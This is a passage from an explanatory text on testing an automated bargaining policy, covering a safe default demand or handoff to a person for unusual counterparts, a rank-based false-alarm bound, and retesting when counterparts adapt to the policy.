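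The policy also needs a safe default, such as demanding 5 or handing the negotiation to a person, for counterparts that behave unlike those in the test. It could switch to this default when a counterpart behaves more unusually than all 59 test counterparts, on a measure chosen in advance. By the rank argument, this would cause a false alarm with at most one in 60 new counterparts from the same population. But the switch can come too late. In the one-round bargaining game, the first sign of an unfamiliar counterpart is the refusal that ends the encounter, so the policy has to start with the safe demand.

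Counterparts may also change in response to the policy, for example by refusing demands they would once have accepted, in the hope of getting lower ones. The original test result may have been correct at the time, but it no longer applies. A rise in refusals among long-standing suppliers is a reason to retest.

The new test should include some counterparts that have had time to practise against the fixed policy before their results count. If suppliers have begun to use the same agent, the test should also include copies of the policy. If the developer has used the earlier results to change the policy, the other test counterparts also need to be new.
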